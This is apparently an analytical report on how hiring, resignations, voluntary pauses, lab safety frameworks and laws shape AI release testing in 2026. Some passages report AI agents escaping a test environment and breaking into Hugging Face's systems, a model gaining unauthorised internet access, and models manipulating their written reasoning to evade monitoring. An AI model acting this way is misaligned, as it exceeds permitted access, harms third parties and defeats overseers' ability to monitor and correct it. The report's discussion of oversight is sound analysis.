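OpenAI launched dots 226 days after announcing the hire, which was slower than Altman seemed to promise in February. The gap counts against the idea that a lab can hire the author of a popular project and start selling a version of it within weeks.

Meta offers a rough comparison. It built a prototype of Muse in the same month that OpenAI hired Steinberger, and launched it three weeks before dots. Meta's Nat Friedman said that Muse was "heavily inspired" by OpenClaw, though his team wrote it from scratch, according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story. Users had noticed that Muse even had a SOUL.md file like OpenClaw's, and Friedman replied that Steinberger had got those things "exactly right".

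The comparison is imperfect because the companies started from different places. Without its delay for security work, Meta might have been more than five months ahead. OpenAI may have had less computing power to spare, or may have wanted to wait for a better model. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only 26 days before dots. If dots needed that model to work well, finishing the rest of the product in June wouldn't have brought the launch forward.

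The gap between the hire and the launch also doesn't rule out that Steinberger made a difference. Suppose he saved OpenAI four weeks, about what studies of other industries would suggest for a very good hire. The project would then have taken 36 weeks without him instead of 32, but an outsider who knew only the two dates couldn't tell that he had shortened it. He could also have improved the product without changing the launch date.

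The three weeks between Muse and dots are too short for OpenAI to have built its agent in response. Muse took about seven months, and OpenAI presumably had most of dots working before Muse came out. Muse's success could still have affected OpenAI's final decisions, such as whether to hold dots back for another month of testing.

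## When safety staff leave, join or threaten to leave

Labs also compete for the people who test their products and argue for delays. When one of them resigns, the lab loses their expertise and someone who might have objected to the next launch. Fear of resignations can also make managers more careful, but this effect ends once the people they fear losing have left.

A lab can lose an objector without losing much skill. OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, left within a year of joining and the company didn't replace her, according to Female Invest's *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. OpenAI replied that ethics there "doesn't live with one owner or team". If so, other staff could do most of her work, but none of them had raising ethical objections as their main job.

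Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, and its managers will postpone a launch if at least 30 of those staff object. Forty think the next launch is too risky. If the 15 most worried resign a month before the launch, only 25 objectors remain and it goes ahead, even though the lab still has 85 safety staff. Hiring 15 equally skilled replacements may not help, because people willing to join at that point are probably less worried than those who left. If all 40 had threatened to resign together, the managers might have postponed the launch without losing anyone.

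### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment and co-led its Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. He resigned in May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. OpenAI disbanded the team, according to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024).

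Leike left OpenAI after its staff had rushed the tests of GPT-4o in about a week, so his departure can't explain the short testing period. The rushed tests may have been one of his reasons for leaving, but he described a decline over several years, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

Other safety staff also left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who described Microsoft's tests in India, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people at the company working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He also described a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research on AGI's risks. If he was right, OpenAI was hearing fewer objections both because safety staff had left and because some who remained were discouraged from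 raising them.

Eleven days after Leike publicly criticized OpenAI, its board set up a Safety and Security Committee. His criticism may have hastened the decision, but OpenAI announced the committee along with the news that it was training its next major model, so it may have planned the committee anyway. Outside testers saw no quick benefit, as METR had only six days with o1-preview that September.

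Leike went to Anthropic, where he became co-leader of an alignment science team. He was now using his skills at a rival, and OpenAI could still learn from whatever his new team published. But he could no longer object to an OpenAI launch from inside the company.

### The resignations of 2026

In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (CNN, 2026). He gave no specific reason, and Anthropic pointed out that he wasn't in charge of its broader safeguards. About two weeks later, Anthropic issued a substantially revised safety policy. It must have been working on the revision before he left, so his resignation is unlikely to have caused it. The revision might have contributed to his resignation, though nothing he published shows that it did.

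OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left at the end of July, after the company merged its safety and research teams. Mia Glaese now runs both and reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. In a memo quoted in aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly". According to The Next Web, Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff a say in decisions about a model from the start, instead of having them act as a last check before launch. Critics answered that a team inside the research division would find it harder to delay a product.

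OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra about two months later, after its own researchers raised concerns, so the merger hadn't left safety staff powerless. It may have helped if those researchers had followed the model since training, but one cancelled release isn't enough to tell whether the new structure works better than the old one.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention, although he had worked on training models, not on safety. His announcement had more than 115 million views within two days. He left after four months at the company, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This makes it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic for money, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would,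 because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His resignation is therefore evidence of what one engineer expected and doesn't show that Anthropic had skipped a test.

Both labs had begun to slow some work before Coxon left. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident led OpenAI to pause some model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Eleven or twelve weeks after Coxon's post, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. Several other things had added to the public pressure behind that delay, and his resignation may have too. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, described the resignation as a fairly ordinary event that happened when people were ready to be alarmed.

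Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic backed much of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies carried on partly because they feared "less responsible" competitors. Both kept their jobs, so staff at Anthropic could evidently criticise the whole industry, including their employer, without resigning.

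Another member of Anthropic's safety team, Joe Benton, had left at the end of August to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that the public can't see how fast the most advanced systems are improving. Benton wants labs to report serious incidents and near misses, and outsiders to check whether labs follow their own safety frameworks. His move took his skills from Anthropic to outside testing, but if METR gets only two or three weeks of access to models, he may now see less of each model than he did as an employee.

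### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, writing that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

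Robinson complained mainly about the company's habits rather than a missing rule. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He accepts that releasing first and repairing later worked for early chatbots, but it makes periodic failures certain, and each failure can do more damage as the systems become more capable. Wallstreetcn's fuller account in Chinese, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or nuclear reactors from melting down. Staff were always rushing to finish the next launch, so they seldom had time to consider major changes.

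He also gave the example of OpenAI's protections, which the company strengthened after the Hugging Face incident but which soon failed again. Its monitoring system raised an alarm without stopping the model, and a person ended the training run two and a half hours later. OpenAI's 35-second halt system would speed up only the last step, ending the run, so it would have saved little time if staff spent most of those two and a half hours noticing the alarm and deciding what to do.

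OpenAI called for safety documentation during training and rewrote its safety framework before Robinson's essay came out. He may have argued for these changes as an employee, but his resignation can't have started them.

His departure doesn't seem to have harmed OpenAI's safety reports so far. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra came out on time, six weeks after his essay, and still included unflattering results. His former colleagues probably followed a routine he had helped to create, so any loss of skill may take longer to appear. On 10 September he had advertised for an editor to work on safety transparency, which suggests the team was already short of people.

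Some readers were less impressed by his timing and argued that people who resign for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). An employee with vested shares can afford to object more easily than a new one, but may still be right about how the company tests its models.

The day before the essay was published, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also dismissed three alignment and safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who was the company's chief futurist until July, objected that the public couldn't judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information was involved. The dismissals may have been an ordinary security measure if the information concerned technical secrets, but if the researchers were trying to warn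 someone about a danger, colleagues may now be more reluctant to do the same.

### Safety staff who join

Labs also recruit safety staff from one another. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, the job of planning for severe risks. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the preparedness team survived past July. Either way, outsiders can learn little from such an appointment about how many people the new leader will have, or whether managers will listen.

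In March OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software lets businesses attack their own AI applications to find weaknesses. The deal gave OpenAI experienced testers and a widely used tool. Promptfoo's customers also use that tool to test products built on other labs' models, so they now depend on a tester that belongs to a competing lab, much as Meta's rivals found themselves depending on Scale AI. OpenAI hasn't documented any change to the checks its own models must pass before release as a result of the purchase.

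Other recruits work on the model itself. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said when he joined Anthropic that he would help design the character of its Claude models. If he succeeds, Claude will behave better, but the improvement wouldn't appear in a count of testing days or delayed launches.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is the recruit with the most formal power. On 9 September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on safety decisions, according to Wallstreetcn. His appointment shows that a safety researcher who leaves a lab can return with more authority than he had as an employee. Christiano had warned of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near future. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra nineteen days after he joined, but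 reports of that decision credit researchers who tested the model and don't mention him, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### Two letters from employees

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft soon announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research unit. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the remaining directors reversed the decision and resigned, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023). The Associated Press couldn't confirm that every signature was genuine (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Within a week Altman was chief executive again, and Hetzner (2023) described the drama as over, or at least paused.

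The board had said that Altman wasn't consistently candid with it, but hadn't accused him of rushing a product, so staff weren't overruling a decision about a launch. Still, a board that can't dismiss a chief executive without losing nearly all the staff will also find it hard to stop a launch that both he and the staff want. Employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

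The OpenAI staff's threat to leave for Microsoft worked because they could move together. Their letter alleged that the board had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with the company's mission. But even if the board had let that happen, the same people would have continued the research at Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors had no authority.

On 28 July 2026 employees of several labs published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research, if that becomes necessary. Signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to more than 1,300. Mowshowitz reproduces the text and an early count of signatures by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

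| | November 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who signed | 97% at OpenAI | 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, 1.9% at Google and DeepMind |
| Addressed to | OpenAI's board | The US government |
| Demand | Directors resign and Altman returns | Tools that would let governments and labs slow development |
| If refused | Staff might leave for Microsoft | No stated consequence |
| Chief executive's position | Would benefit | Anthropic's signed, and OpenAI's supported it |

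The percentages for 2026 use staff numbers from LinkedIn, which include salespeople and other non-researchers, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher. Some signatories were also unusually influential, including OpenAI's chief scientist and head of safety, and Meta's chief scientist. If they had threatened to resign, their labs would have risked losing far more than a small percentage of the workforce.

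But the signatories made no such threat, and their managers mostly agreed with them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff who can easily change jobs can force a reluctant lab to be careful. It is better evidence that labs feel pressure from rivals, because more than a thousand insiders endorsed a statement that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They may be right about the pressure without knowing whether it has shortened any particular test.

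The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the labs, "They could just stop." His objection is fair to the chief executives who signed, since they set their companies' schedules, but less fair to ordinary engineers, who can stop only their own work. Other critics doubted that China would wait, or suspected that large labs wanted rules that would keep out smaller ones.

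### Anthropic as the result of a departure

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI together and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI lost their skills and a group of people likely to raise safety objections, who could now set the rules at their own lab.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but initially kept it from the public, partly to avoid speeding up competition. It released Claude in March 2023. Later that year it published its first safety policy, and within months OpenAI and then Google DeepMind published their own frameworks. Anthropic's example probably encouraged them, although governments were also asking labs for such policies.

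By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading competitors. Nolan reported in September that it might go public at a value approaching $2 trillion. In Gan's model, a third racing lab makes a catastrophe much more likely. But the model treats all labs as identical, so it leaves out the possibility Anthropic's founders hoped for, that the third lab would be more careful than the others. Their lab would have to be careful enough, or set a good enough example, to offset the extra competition.

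No one can know what OpenAI would have done if the staff who left had stayed. They might have delayed some launches. They might also have lost the argument and left later, perhaps after helping OpenAI build a larger lead, which in some models would have given it more time to test. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will act as responsibly. Each lab that believes this about its rivals has a reason to hurry, even if only one of them is right.

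### Bengio's case for leaving

On 8 October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier labs. The argument of Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, has five main premises:

1. AI may cause a catastrophe, and no level of risk of one is acceptable.
2. No company or country is prepared to build advanced AI safely.
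3. Safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.
4. Governments probably won't regulate the companies in time.
5. Safety researchers can do useful work elsewhere, for example at LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build AI that people can control.

Bengio concedes that lab employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, and he doesn't condemn those who stay. He also has an interest in whether they leave, because he is recruiting from the labs too. LawZero has more than $200 million in new funding from Canada and Germany and needs researchers.

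Someone can accept the first, second and fourth premises and still stay at a lab. Hubinger comes close to this position, since he thinks that the danger is large and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. The dispute is mostly about what safety staff achieve in their current jobs.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra supports both sides. Its testers found a serious fault, OpenAI supplied a corrected version, and the launch went ahead. The testers made the public safer if OpenAI would otherwise have released the faulty model, but if it would have cancelled the launch, they made a dangerous kind of product easier to ship, as Bengio fears. SecureBio is an outside group, but employees who find and fix faults face the same uncertainty.

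Benton says another common reason for staying was his colleagues' fear that less conscientious people would replace them. Bengio rejects a similar argument when companies make it, but it is stronger when an individual tester makes it, because a lab that loses a tester may still launch on the same day with one fewer check. Losing an experienced training engineer may delay a launch by several weeks. Bengio's appeal therefore seems more persuasive for engineers like Coxon, who make models more capable, than for the safety staff it mainly addresses.

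A participant in *Debate*, an online exchange about the ethics of working at AI companies, set a stricter test for staying. The participant compared safety staff to the people who made the Manhattan Project's work safer, and argued that someone with a concrete plan for preventing a disaster should stay even if it has only a 10 per cent chance of working. A vague hope of being useful isn't enough under this test. The participant also recommended rising through a flawed institution and quitting publicly if it did something especially bad. A researcher can do that only once at each lab, and years of salary and shares may make it harder to recognise when to quit.

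Employees can also stay at a lab and voice their objections publicly. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Buteau and Bagiński argue that many people who joined labs to make AI safer would prefer a ban on building artificial general intelligence, and that they should say so openly. This keeps their skills inside the lab while letting the public hear their objections. It depends on the employer tolerating public dissent, and staff at OpenAI may feel less sure of that tolerance since the three dismissals.

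A researcher deciding whether to stay at a lab could check when an employee's objection last changed a release there. At OpenAI, a recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra. If the New York Times' sources are right, Meta launched Muse despite known security problems.

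## Rules that decide whether a launch can wait

A tester who objects to a launch is in a stronger position if a written rule requires the launch to wait. Such a rule could also keep testing constant when a lab hires a rival's best engineer or a competitor launches first. How well it works depends mostly on who can waive it, because the managers who most want to launch may also be allowed to make exceptions.

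### What the labs' own policies allow

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

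OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Suppose 100 criminals want help with an attack and OpenAI's model refuses them all. Those refusals may prevent 100 attempts if no other model can help, but only ten if 90 of the criminals can switch to an unprotected rival. Honest users put up with the same inconvenience either way. But if OpenAI weakens its safeguards in response, the rival might repair its model a month later, and OpenAI's model would then be the easier one to misuse.

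The clause is fairly narrow. It applies only after a rival has released something, so a rumoured launch or an alarming hire wouldn't trigger it. It also covers only safeguards, so OpenAI would still have to test what its model could do.

Under another passage in the framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models, when it judges whether the safeguards for any launch are sufficient. The passage does not require OpenAI to disclose this publicly. A rival's launch could therefore lower the standard slightly without OpenAI ever using the clause, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

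As with any launch, OpenAI's chief executive has the final say in both cases unless the board steps in, and can also approve changes to the framework. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it placed Astra at that level. The April 2025 version still appears to be in force.

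Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter on paper. Version 2.2, from May 2025, included a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. In it, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation, according to Firstpost.

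This is unusually direct evidence that rivals lead labs to loosen their release gates, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. But Anthropic was describing competition in general and didn't mention hiring. A company may also find it easier to blame its rivals than to admit that it might not meet its own standard.

Anthropic may have given up less than the headlines suggested, because a footnote in its earlier policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether the company had ever promised to pause even if others did not. One quoted an earlier description of such policies, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and thought it would be odd to read that as depending on what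 others did.

Time reported that Anthropic's new policy committed the company to matching or exceeding competitors' safety efforts, and to delaying development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Hiring could therefore affect safety directly. If a rival recruited enough of Anthropic's engineers to overtake it, the commitment to delay would no longer apply, and Anthropic could go ahead with a model it would otherwise have delayed.

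Version 3.4, which Anthropic lists as current, took effect on 8 July and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic can also keep a rule but change the threshold that triggers it. Its August risk report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic chooses the thresholds it has to follow, whether an update makes them stricter or looser.

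### Assessors inside OpenAI

An outside evaluator is less likely than a manager to care about a launch date. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI announced the first four groups of evaluators on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
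| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Many safety researchers said much the same to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the access, which its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as more than outsiders usually get but "not comparable" to an employee's.

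Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides whether they can see more than was first agreed, and may ask for confidential information to be removed from the report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and was refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that assessors have this right to explain the limits of their work. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether a model had no faults or the assessors had no chance to find them.

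None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a launch. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can. But OpenAI releases a new model every month or two, so it could launch one before a six-week assessment ends. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. This is sensible for security flaws, since publishing early would help attackers, but it also means the public may learn of a fault only after the launch.

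Competition for staff could weaken these assessments too. A tester who hopes to work for a lab has a reason to judge it leniently, and a lab may offer several times what a non-profit pays. One METR researcher recently left for OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The sale would have made Goodfire part of the company it was assessing.

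OpenAI's protocols for the programme include disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. A wait of a month would hardly change a tester's incentives, but two years might discourage good people from becoming assessors. California's ban on most non-competes would probably make such a rule hard to enforce against an individual, so it depends largely on the lab not making job offers during the wait. Because OpenAI is both a party to the rule and the likely employer, the rule would be easier to trust if an outside body had to approve and publish any exceptions.

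### Pauses by one lab at a time

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting in February 2026 that no company could slow down without help from regulators. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some work without such help.

| Lab | Date | What it paused | Reason |
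|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and early signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | 30 November until at least January | The main training run of its next model | More work on security and alignment, with no incident behind it |
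| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for its first 14 days | An experiment in slowing the use of AI to build AI |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI presented the August pause as a response to two developments within several weeks. Anthropic argued at the time that it didn't need to pause because its safeguards were holding, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Three months later, Anthropic delayed its next model even though nothing had gone wrong. Both labs therefore seem able to withstand short pauses, despite the doubts Anthropic's chief executive expressed in February.

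A pause in training doesn't necessarily delay products. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, during its second pause. It had already finished the model that dots run on, and a problem with a different model had led to the pause. Counting pauses would make September look like a cautious month at OpenAI, even though the company also released one of its riskiest products then.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's six-week delay to training and the 14-day wait. In their December reaction to the essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Most of the progress that leads to dangerous systems will continue, because Anthropic is still running smaller experiments and its rivals haven't stopped.

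The estimate suggests that one lab acting alone can do little to give the rest of the world more time. But the delay does give Anthropic six more weeks to make that model safer. A lab that delayed before every large training run could release much safer models without noticeably changing when someone builds a dangerous one.

The same reasoning applies to hiring. If stopping one lab's main training run for six weeks changes that date by two or three days, an engineer who saves one lab four weeks might bring it forward by about two days. The comparison is rough, because speeding up and slowing down may not have equal effects. But it suggests that key engineers affect which lab gets there first more than when it happens.

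Every one of these pauses was also voluntary, so the lab that began it could end it whenever it liked.

### The argument about slowing down together

In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing at full speed for much longer. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs share a safety standard. He wants the labs' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.

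His reason is partly technical. Labs check for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but newer models can manipulate that text and sometimes finish complicated tasks without writing any. A lab that loses this way of checking needs more time to develop another. Yet Pachocki also thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. Kahn calls this a circular argument that OpenAI hasn't fully resolved.

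Amodei also wants common rules. His outline for legislation includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. It also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. He opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Amodei is more hopeful about the effect of hiring than most people in this debate. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. By this account, competition for engineers makes labs more careful, as long as enough engineers want careful employers. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures, but it plausibly explains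 some of the copying between labs. This pressure would work best for practices that recruits can observe, such as publishing a safety policy, and less well for an extra week of tests that nobody outside the company hears about.

Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, thinks each lab can pace itself without common rules. Meta's launch of Muse partly supports his view, because the company held the product back for months without any law or agreement requiring it to. But the launch also supports his opponents if the New York Times is right that he ended the wait because of a start-up with 14 employees. Self-pacing also doesn't address the fear that a careful lab will fall behind, which stopped Anthropic from keeping its old promise.

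David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. The charge fits the lengthy risk assessments and resident evaluators better than the 90-day wait, because they cost a large company a small share of its budget and might cost a new one most of its money. The wait would mainly hold back whoever has the strongest model, which might well be Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as California has.

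Labs have a legal reason to want the government involved, because an agreement among competitors to delay their products could break US antitrust law, even if its purpose is safety. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* commits OpenAI to combining collective action by the labs with government measures on the pace of development, but leaves the detailed proposals for later. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

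### What the law requires before a release

A lab can't waive a law, but the laws in force mostly require labs to describe their precautions and let them choose which ones to take. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted that new legislation increasingly relies on the frameworks companies write for themselves, and assessed what twelve of these frameworks commit each company to do.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
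|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report by the day a new model launches | Similar, plus reporting serious incidents within 72 hours | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
| Can officials stop a launch? | No | No | They can restrict or withdraw a model |
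| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law makes a lab's promises more binding. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of a rival and didn't admit it publicly, it would break its own framework and might therefore break the law. But a lab can weaken its framework first, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also small for a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, which takes in that much in less than an hour.

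New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2025, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's, and they removed the prohibition. The amended law will give New York officials more information about what labs do, but no way to delay a launch.

The European rules are the strongest of the three. A fine of 3 per cent would cost that same company $300 million, which is enough to affect a decision about a launch date. The code of practice gives labs a way to show that they comply, and its minimum of 20 business days for most outside testing is one of the few published standards for testing time. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Meta still has to comply with the Act itself, but it can try to show its compliance in other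 ways.

These laws apply to models, so they have little effect on a personal agent built on a model that is already on sale. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, which is far above any known fault in Muse. Ordinary product law may matter more. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. A lab can't avoid that liability by rewriting its safety framework, although people can claim only after they have been harmed.

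### Who can report a rushed launch

Rules about testing are hard to enforce unless someone inside the lab can report a breach. OpenAI's exit agreements once forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested shares, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes. OpenAI abandoned the practice in 2024 after she reported it.

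California now prohibits labs from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to investigate it. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer like Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, might not qualify. The report must also concern a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, so the law probably wouldn't have covered the Meta employees who complained internally about Muse's faults.

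New York's general whistleblower law covers current and former employees and contractors in any industry, including those who report a substantial danger to public safety. In August 2026, the European Union extended its whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors and job applicants, to breaches of the AI Act. Going to the press is riskier than going to a regulator almost everywhere. This matters in AI because a regulator that cannot stop a launch can do little with a warning received the week before.

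The labs also have internal procedures for reporting concerns. Under the Preparedness Framework, any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation and ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic prohibits retaliation for reports that it has broken its safety policy. A tester can use these channels immediately, but the managers who set the launch date may be able to influence the response.

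### The bills before Congress

Three major proposals would give the US government more control, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the newsletter Transformer published in December 2026. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how the regulator used its power to block releases. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a check that a lab can't waive, because someone outside the company would have to approve each advanced model before its release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability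 could cover some of the harm a personal agent does. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current pace OpenAI might release ten or more models in that time.

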